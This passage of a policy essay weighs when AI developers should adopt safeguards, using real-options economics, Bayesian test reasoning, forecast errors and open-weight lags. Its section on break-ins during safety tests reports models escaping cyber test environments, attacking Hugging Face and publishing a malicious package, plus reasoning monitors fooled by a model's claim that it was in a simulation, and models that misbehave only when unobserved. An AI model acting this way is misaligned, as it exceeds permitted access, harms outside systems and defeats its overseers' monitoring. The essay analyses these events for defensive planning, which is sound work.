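### If the early precaution does not fit

So far we have assumed that a precaution taken now works as well as one taken after the trigger. This assumption favors acting now, because a developer that acts before anyone has seen the danger may protect against the wrong thing. For instance, a filter built to stop one kind of dangerous advice may do little about a later model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself.

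Suppose acting now removes only a share f of the loss. Its average cost is then

C + p(1 − f)D

which is 10 + 100(1 − f) in the example. This is less than the 24.9 that waiting costs only if f is above about 0.85. An early precaution that removes 80 percent of the loss costs 30, so the developer would do better to wait.

In general, f has to exceed 1 − (F(R) − T), where T is the 7.2 percent threshold from the original rule. Waiting fails 22 percent of the time, so an early precaution that fails almost as often adds little benefit for its higher price. The objection is serious because few people could be confident that a safeguard designed years in advance would remove 85 percent of the harm.

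But the figure of 0.85 is for a developer that acts early and does nothing more when the trigger fires. If the developer then pays another 10 for a second precaution that fits perfectly, the early precaution is needed only when the second comes too late, and it is worth having if f is above about 0.45. The figure also depends on the assumption that precautions taken after the trigger always fit. If a late precaution removes only 90 percent of the loss even when it is ready in time, acting now without a second precaution is better than waiting once f is above about 0.77.

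Preparation can fit badly too, but less is lost when it does. Suppose that it suits the danger with probability u, and that otherwise the developer has wasted 2 and must still pay the full 10 and take six months. Preparing is then better than waiting if u is above about 0.11, and better than an early precaution that fits perfectly if u is above about 0.91. The risk of poor fit is therefore a good reason to prepare rather than act now, but rarely a reason to do nothing.

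Waiting may also fail to make the right precaution clear, because the trigger may show that a model is dangerous without showing which safeguard works. The economists Crouzet and Eberly make this point about drug companies, which can't learn whether a drug will pass its trials by waiting and have to run them to find out. Using a model that Pindyck published in 1993, they show that when a firm learns a project's value only by investing in it, more uncertainty can lead to more investment. The firm can abandon the project if the results are poor, and this option is worth more when the results are harder to predict.

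Some safeguards probably have to be built and tested before anyone knows whether they work. For example, a developer can't find out whether a filter resists determined attackers until someone has built a version and attacked it. In such cases, the developer should count the test results as part of what it gets for the 2 it spends on preparation.

### Projects that take years to build

The counterpart of response time in investment economics is called time to build or investment lag. In one of the first real options models of it, published by Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck in 1987, a firm can spend only a limited amount each year, so a large project takes years even if the firm wants to finish sooner. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, review the later work and report that this limit made the firm delay its investment. A firm that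 will earn nothing for several years needs a better prospect before it starts.

*Investment Lags*, a 1996 paper by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, found instead that uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner when there is a long lag between ordering a plant and receiving it. Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in a paper also titled *Investment Lags*, set out the model. A firm can order a plant that will produce one unit per period. The plant arrives after a fixed lag, and the firm pays for it on delivery. Meanwhile, the product's price moves up and down at random. If it has fallen too far, the firm can abandon the project, sometimes at a cost.

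The firm must therefore decide at what price to begin building and at what price to give up. In one example that Al-Foraih and colleagues solve, the lag is six years, each unit costs 1 to produce, and abandoning the plant is free. The firm should begin when the price reaches about 1.15 and give up if it falls to about 0.79.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner. A plant will cost 100 on delivery, and by then its sales will be worth either 120 or 80, with equal probability. A firm that has already ordered one takes it if sales are worth 120, for a gain of 20, and abandons it otherwise, for a gain of 0. Its expected gain is 10. If the two possible values are instead 160 and 40, the expected gain is 30. The average value of the sales is still 100, but having a plant on order is worth three times as much.

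A firm that has not ordered misses most of this. If the market turns out well, it can only start building then, and the plant will take years to complete. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda explain the result this way. Uncertainty still increases the benefit of waiting, because the firm may avoid a bad investment, but it also increases the cost of waiting, and can increase the cost by more. The owner of the widget factory did not face this added cost because the factory took no time to build.

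### An electric utility with one year or eight

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, give a numerical example of a company that must meet a growing but uncertain demand for electricity. Demand rises by 350 megawatts a year on average. A shortage costs 250 dollars a year for each missing kilowatt, and unused capacity costs 100 dollars a year per kilowatt. New capacity costs 1,000 dollars per kilowatt, plus 100 million dollars for each plant regardless of its size. The interest rate is 5 percent.

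If a plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the utility wait longer, which is the usual result. When demand is almost predictable, the utility starts a new plant once it is about 70 megawatts short. When demand is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 450 megawatts, it waits until it is about 440 megawatts short. At the average rate of demand growth, this delays construction by about a year.

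If a plant takes eight years to build, the utility starts the next one while it still has roughly 2,200 megawatts to spare, counting plants already under construction, because demand will probably grow by 2,800 megawatts before the new plant is ready. With this delay, more uncertainty makes the utility start a few weeks earlier.

Bar-Ilan and colleagues explain the change by the risks the utility faces. If it could build instantly, it would never risk a shortage, because it could add capacity as soon as demand rose. Its only risk would be building a plant it did not need, which is a reason to wait. With a long lag it also risks a shortage, which is a reason to build earlier, and the two effects largely cancel out. Without discounting, they cancel out exactly once the lag is longer than a certain length, so uncertainty has no effect on when the utility builds.

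With the figures above, including a shortage cost of 250 dollars per kilowatt, that critical lag is only 0.8 years. It rises to 1.7 years if a shortage costs 100 dollars per kilowatt, and to 7.2 years if it costs 10 dollars. The ordinary advice to wait under uncertainty therefore stops applying at a shorter lag when shortages are more expensive.

### How general the result is

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution, and finds when each result holds. If the lag is short enough, more uncertainty always discourages investment. If the lag is long enough, the relationship follows an upside-down U. A working version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, makes clear that this shape describes the profit level at which the firm invests. As uncertainty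 grows from a low level, the firm at first waits for a higher profit. Beyond some point, more uncertainty leads it to accept a lower profit and so invest sooner. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

A long lag therefore does not guarantee that uncertainty will hasten investment. In the conventional results, longer lags and more uncertainty both make a firm wait for a higher payoff before investing. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, add that these results fail if the project is sufficiently reversible or its value grows fast enough.

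Most of the studies of real firms that Jeon and Nishihara review support the conventional view that firms invest less when they are more uncertain. One exception is a study of American copper mines, which found that uncertainty increased investment in projects that took time to build. Another found the same effect in British industries that spend heavily on research and advertising. Jeon and Nishihara think that time to build may explain these exceptions, but say that this needs more testing.

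These models all assume that the firm knows how long the project will take, but in practice it often does not. Jeon and Nishihara mention the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3, which was due to be finished in 2009 and was finished in 2022. In their model, uncertainty about how long a project will take always makes a firm invest earlier than it would if the duration were fixed at the same average.

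The reason is discounting. They use an interest rate of 8 percent and revenue that grows by 2 percent a year, so each year's delay reduces the value of the project by about 6 percent. Because that is a percentage of a shrinking amount, the firm gains more when the project finishes four years early than it loses when the project finishes four years late. If m is the average time to build and v its variance, the uncertain lag is worth about the same as a fixed lag of

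m − (net discount rate × v) / 2

A project that is equally likely to take one year or nine is therefore about as good as one that is certain to take four and a half years.

An uncertain completion time can also be an advantage for a safeguard, depending on how the warning time is distributed. Under the exponential distribution it is, because a constant hazard reduces the value of a late safeguard in the same way that interest reduces the value of late revenue. In the example with an average warning of 24 months, a response that always takes six months fails 22.1 percent of the time, while one that is equally likely to take one month or 11 fails 20.4 percent of the time. But if the warning is always eight months, the six-month response never fails and the uncertain one fails half the time. A developer that is fairly sure how long it has should therefore pay more for a response that reliably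 finishes within that time.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The example uses precise figures for p and F(R), but nobody has such figures for AI. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people do not know the probabilities themselves. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers an investor who responds by planning for the worst growth rate that seems possible.

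In Delaney's example, a project costs 100 and pays a single sum at the end. The next table applies her formula to this example with a lag of eight years, and gives the value the project must reach before the investor goes ahead.

| Growth rate the investor plans for | No lag | Eight-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent a year, known | 235 | 106 |
| −10 percent a year, the worst case | 116 | 258 |

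An investor who knows that the project will grow starts sooner if there is a lag, because the project's value will rise during construction. An investor who fears the worst starts sooner if there is no lag, because taking the payment at once lets her escape the uncertainty. With a long lag, she can't escape it, so she waits for a higher value than in any of the other three cases.

Delaney's result is a reason not to assume that long lags always favor early action on a commercial project, but the worst case for a precaution is usually different. A cautious investor fears that the project will turn out to be worth little, whereas a cautious developer fears a short warning, because the precaution is worth most when the danger is real and arrives quickly. If the developer thinks that F(R) could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent and plans for the worst, it uses 50 percent and doesn't wait. Delaney's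 result does apply if the developer mainly doubts that the precaution will work, because the worst case is then a useless safeguard that costs 10.

### From power plants to safeguards

The electric utility model is probably the closest of these to AI precautions. Demand for electricity grows whether or not the company is ready, much as AI capabilities may grow while a developer is still building its safeguards. If the cost of a shortage doubles, the utility with an eight-year lag starts its next plant roughly ten months earlier, when it has about 300 megawatts more to spare. A higher D has the same effect in the rule above.

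The comparison fails where the harm is permanent. A utility that finishes a plant late pays for the shortage while it lasts and then recovers. A developer gains little by finishing its security upgrade a month after thieves have taken a model's weights. The utility's costs also rise gradually with the length of the shortage, while a catastrophe may cause all of its damage in the first month. Both differences strengthen the case for starting early, so the few weeks by which uncertainty brings forward the utility's next plant are a poor guide for a developer.

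Bar-Ilan and Strange's result also relies on the firm being able to abandon a project. In their model the firm pays nothing until delivery, so it can start a project and abandon it at little loss if the market falls. An AI developer building a safeguard can sometimes abandon it after a false alarm, but it usually pays as the work proceeds. In American commercial construction, according to a study that Jeon and Nishihara cite, developers abandon about a third of projects in the planning phase but fewer than 1 percent once construction has begun. If safeguards are similar, they can be abandoned mostly during preparation, and the argument that uncertainty should make people start sooner applies better to preparation than to the full precaution.

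A firm in these models can also see the price of its product at any time, whereas a developer sees the danger only through tests, whose results may be late or ambiguous. This makes it harder to know when to start and when it is safe to stop.

Finally, the firm in these models bears the whole cost of being late, including the sales it misses, but an AI developer may not. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only 5 percent of the loss of 1,000 and other people would bear the rest. Its D is then 50, and waiting costs it 3.9, preparing 4.4 and acting now 10. It will choose to wait, even though preparing is cheapest for society as a whole.

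## How much warning tests, forecasts and incidents give

The two probabilities in the calculation above can only be estimated. Capability tests mostly help estimate p, the probability that the danger is real. Forecasts and the speed at which capabilities spread help estimate F(R), the probability that the warning is too short. Incidents can help estimate both if someone notices them.

### Tests that most models now pass

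After Anthropic's models passed the quick biology tests, the company was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A model that passes may know the textbook answers and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. In some cases, the models had clearly come close to the capability levels in Anthropic's policy, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

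In May 2025, Anthropic switched on safeguards while still unsure whether they were needed. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Acting early worked within the company but did little to get other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade them, but a developer that is itself unsure can't make that case well.

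Better evidence requires watching people do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

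The study mainly tested whether participants could complete three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube as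 more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the result therefore doesn't prove that the risk was low. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

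The other problem is that the results were old by the time the paper appeared on February 18, 2026. The first session had taken place almost eight months earlier, and Anthropic had since released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had waited for this trial before switching on its safeguards, it would have switched them on about nine months later than it did, and the result would still not have settled whether they were necessary.

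### What a noisy result does to the probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a test result should make to someone's estimate. Let a be the chance of seeing the result if the danger is real, and b the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real. After the result, the chance that the danger is real is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a developer starts with p = 10 percent, as in the earlier example. It counts a model as dangerous if it triples a beginner's odds of completing the work, and it takes the alternative to be that the model gives no help at all. A trial like this one would then find a significant effect 73 percent of the time if the danger is real, and about 5 percent of the time if it is not, since 5 percent is the usual cutoff. A trial that finds nothing significant leaves

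0.1 × 0.27 / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1 percent

The table compares this with a quick knowledge test, whose figures are invented. Nearly all dangerous models pass it, but so do nine in ten harmless ones.

| Result | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Chance of danger afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fails the quick test | 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Model passes the quick test | 99% | 90% | 10.9% |
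| Trial finds no significant effect | 27% | 95% | 3.1% |
| Trial finds a significant effect | 73% | 5% | 62% |

Passing the quick test raises the estimate only from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. A failure would be very informative, but developers of leading models now rarely see one.

The trial lowers p from 10 percent to 3.1 percent, which is enough to change a decision. At 10 percent, acting now was cheaper than waiting if the chance of too short a warning was above 7.2 percent. At 3.1 percent, that threshold is about 25 percent. A developer that needs six months to respond has a 22 percent chance of too short a warning, so waiting is now slightly cheaper than acting (9.0 against 10).

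But suppose the developer thinks that doubling a beginner's odds would already be dangerous. The trial would miss an effect of that size 64 percent of the time, so a non-significant result lowers p only to 7.0 percent. The threshold is then about 11 percent, and acting now is still better than waiting. People can therefore accept the same trial and draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much help is too much. Preparing has the smallest loss of the three options in both cases, at about 5 and 7.

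This calculation is rough because it uses only the fact that the main result was not significant. The completion counts are a little more reassuring than that, and the step-by-step results a little less. The estimate is also for the models of mid-2025, so anyone applying it to a newer model has to raise it again, by an amount the trial didn't measure.

### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

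A good forecast could give more warning than any test, because nobody has to build a dangerous model first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

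| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
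| AI solves a famous open maths problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, and was more bullish than most of its members. Todd also expected a score of 97 percent in 2030. Anyone who had planned around that forecast would have counted on at least four years before models reached that score, but they came close to it in about one.

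Suppose a developer believes the average warning time is 24 months, but capabilities grow twice as fast as it expects, so the true average is 12. If its response takes six months, the chance of responding too late is 39 percent, not the 22 percent it expects. The costs from the earlier example change as follows.

| Strategy | Average warning of 24 months | Average warning of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
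| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 24.9 | 42.1 |
| Prepare, then act at the trigger | 8.3 | 12.2 |

The developer would choose to prepare, when it would have done better to act at once. Faster progress also brings the trigger itself forward, perhaps before the preparation is complete, so a forecast that is too slow costs the developer time on both sides of the trigger. (How far below the danger level the trigger should then sit is a separate calculation.)

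The record of AI forecasts is too mixed to support assuming that everything will arrive sooner than forecasters think. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at forecasts for 2025 and found the median mostly close. For FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40 percent and the actual figure was 40.7. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. This biggest miss matters because cyberattacks are one of the dangers that developers most need to see coming.

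Todd's errors also had causes that a forecaster can fix. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025 and reports doing better since. If other forecasters have done the same, a developer that assumes progress will be twice as fast as every new forecast predicts will overcorrect.

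A high test score does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Forecasters therefore overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory in roughly the same period that they underestimated its performance on benchmarks. Todd notes that most of them were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. It seems reasonable to bring forward the date when a model is expected to pass a given test, but the date of serious harm may not move by the same amount.

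### The lag before anyone can download it

A company that offers a model only through its own service, known as a closed model, can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These controls don't help once people can download a model with similar abilities. After the first closed model gains a dangerous capability, an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, will probably have it before long. Researchers can measure the lag between the two, which is a warning time.

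*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "a preparation time" for people who defend computer systems. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On the company network attack, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

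Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, made a similar estimate with GLM-5.3, a later version of the same model. The lag is shorter for capabilities in general. On December 3, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two earlier estimates of the general lag.

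| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the rows for cybersecurity do not show that the lag has started growing again.

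The lag also varies between releases. According to Raschka, five prominent open-weight models were 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days behind at launch. A defender who needed 100 days to respond would have been late for three of them, and one who needed 60 days would have been in time for all five. Five models are too few to give a reliable F(R), but the estimate comes from real data, and no such estimate exists for most AI dangers.

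A past lag still doesn't reliably predict the next one. AISI says its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded. US policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot surprised them by releasing Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding.

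However, that episode is easy to overread, because a model can catch up in one skill and remain well behind in another. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts the release of Kimi K3 with a statement Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made ten weeks earlier. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Barry's October estimate of six to seven months is still at the low end of Amodei's range. A defender therefore needs to know the lag for the capability that matters.

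This measure leaves out some dangers. The lag is counted from when a company releases a closed model, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Insiders may therefore have months more warning than everyone else. If someone steals a closed model's weights, there may be no lag.

Criminals can also find new uses for models that are already public. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's defenders had only as long as it took to deliver the update, regardless of how far GLM-5.3 was behind the closed models.

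### Break-ins during safety tests

The lag also doesn't help when the closed model itself does the damage, as several did in 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that someone had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible, TechCentral.ie reported. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models got out, partly through a previously unknown software flaw.

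This prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The library's security systems removed the package, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

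In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It dated from January, so the earliest sign had gone unread for about seven months. If anyone had found it at the time, Anthropic would have had roughly three months to check its test environments before the April break-in. OpenAI may have missed a chance too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen signs of trouble beforehand. A developer that stores its test records but checks only a sample may have much less warning time than it thinks, because a sign gives no warning until somebody reads it.

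Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behavior this serious. Anthropic had seen milder versions, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' login details. But it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and looked partly real and partly simulated.

Anthropic also underestimated the seriousness of the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after concluding that the models had been biased towards reading real systems as simulated and had pursued the task recklessly. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the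 evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

The first explanation suggested an easy fix to the network settings, while the second required changes to how Anthropic trains and tests its models. Incidents are rarely false alarms, but a developer can still misjudge the size of the problem for weeks.

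Both companies responded. Anthropic paused its cyber tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment before the action runs, and set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models. It has since added tests for the behavior it had missed. OpenAI tightened its own test environment, which slowed its research somewhat, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cites the attack.

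These warnings were useful because the damage was limited and the companies could still act on what they learned. They also came about because one developer's disclosure led another to look. Whether such warnings slow a race between developers is a separate question.

As one of its new defenses, Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch this kind of behavior.

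### Dangers that give no sign

A trigger works for a danger that grows gradually, with weaker versions appearing before the serious one. Help with hacking is a fairly good example, because researchers can watch models move from beginners' tasks to experts' tasks. Even then, how gradual the danger looks depends on how often someone tests for it. If capability jumps between two tests, as it did in April 2026, the first model to show a warning sign may already have reached the danger level.

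Other dangers may have no weaker version that anyone can observe. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it is sure it is not being tested. Its test results would stay good until the first serious incident, and harm might already be under way by then. There is no proof that any current model is like this, but it is hard to rule out with tests. The two newer Claude models took harmful actions in the simulated exercise only after stating that it was a simulation. That was correct, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

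A trigger has no value against such a danger, and neither does a faster response. The only choice is to take the precaution now or accept the risk. In the running example, taking the precaution means paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 100.

A developer usually doesn't know which kind of danger it faces. The earlier example put the chance that a real danger gives no usable sign at 10 percent. If that chance is s instead, preparing and then waiting for the trigger costs about

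8.3 + 95s

which is more than the 10 that acting now costs once s is above about 2 percent. The case for preparing therefore needs a great deal of confidence in the trigger.

It is hard to have that much confidence after 2026, when a company with an extensive testing programme took seven months to find a break-in by its own model. Acting now still risks a poor fit, but some simple precautions may avoid that. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins by its models would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting them off would not have required anyone to predict how the models would behave.

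## How long safeguards take and what can be prepared in advance

Cutting a test environment off from the internet is fairly quick, but most safeguards take longer. The earlier calculations assumed that the developer would need six months to respond, or one month if it had prepared. Real cases suggest that six months is realistic only for an organisation that has already done much of the work.

### Where the time goes

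A response has five stages. People have to notice the sign, confirm that the danger is real, decide to act, build the safeguard and bring it into effect. The table gives one case for each stage.

| Stage | Case | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Anthropic finds its model's January 2026 break-in | About 7 months |
| Confirming | Anthropic tries to establish whether a May 2025 model needs stronger safeguards | Unresolved after 9 months |
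| Deciding | Anthropic agrees to rewrite its scaling policy, released in February 2026 | About a year |
| Building | Anthropic prepares the safeguards it promised in September 2023 | 20 months |
| Taking effect | New York's AI safety law, signed in December 2025, comes into force | About 12 months |

These times come from different cases, so their sum is not a typical response time. But building is not the only slow stage.

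A developer's testing schedule limits how soon it can notice a new capability. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, this change raises the average delay before the next test from six weeks to three months. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status also takes longer when the model is near a threshold.

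The year in the third row comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. A company can decide much faster in an emergency: in July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's admission.

The stages can also overlap. In the nine-month timeline given earlier, the company spent two months confirming the danger, one deciding and six building. If it had started building at the first sign of danger, it would have finished in six months. With an average warning of 24 months, this lowers the chance of being too late from 31 to 22 percent and reduces the expected harm in the running example by about 9. The company will sometimes build safeguards it doesn't need, but the wasted spending averages at most 1.8, even if further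 tests would have exposed every false alarm.

### From promise to working safeguard

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, consists of deployment safeguards, meant to stop people from using a model to cause a catastrophe, and security safeguards, meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing its weights. In September 2023 Anthropic was preparing these measures and thought they might become relevant "in the next year or two". Thirteen months later, it had many of the security measures in place but was still building the deployment safeguards.

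Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to use ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model even if tests had not shown that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to start finding faults in the safeguards. It switched them on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had also added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

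The safeguards were working 20 months after the promise, but only about three months after the decision to use them. The second period was short because most of the building was already done. Neither period is a clean measure of response time, since no test had confirmed a danger and Anthropic was not working against a fixed deadline.

On May 14, 2025, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can request access to systems that handle the weights. Karnofsky says that some people had understood the standard to cover these employees, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

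Much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without its policy, but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. About 5 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks at the time.

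The burden is heavier for a small company. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director (Painter, 2025) mentions a developer with about 30 employees whose staff might have to stop all other work to meet such security requirements.

Anthropic's early work on safeguards should make its next response faster. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against it within days to weeks. This requires already having classifiers to retrain and a monitoring system to find the jailbreaks. Anthropic can also switch the safeguards off if it concludes that a model does not need them, which would save the running costs but not recover the money spent building them.

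### Security against the strongest attackers

ASL-3 does not cover government hackers who target Anthropic specifically. A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, sets out what it would take to stop them. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking model weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. SL1 protects against amateurs and SL3 against organised criminals and insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

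The measures for SL5 include isolated networks for training and research, special hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic has introduced a preliminary version of these limits. Because the weights are large, slowing the transfer gives the security team more time to notice a theft and stop it. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to copy them, but at 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about 116 days.

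According to Anthropic, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is that developers sell their models over the internet. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think current commercial products and practices cannot protect any internet-connected system against a state. A developer could isolate its systems, but Karnofsky thinks the necessary measures are incompatible with developing AI quickly, at least for now.

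Estimates of how long SL5 would take are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests it could take five years of research and development. In February 2026 Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights against states within about two years, unless it paused development, "potentially for years", or restricted use of its models so severely that the effect was similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the company would need this protection within those two years.

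The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading developers are between SL2 and SL3.

If SL5 takes five years and the average warning is 24 months, a developer that waits for the trigger will be too late 92 percent of the time. Preparation that saves a year lowers this only to 86 percent. Under the exponential distribution, saving one month reduces the chance of being late about nine times as much when the response takes six months as when it takes five years. Modest preparation is therefore not enough for SL5, and a developer that expects to need it has to start the main work before the trigger fires.

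### What governments require, and how long it took

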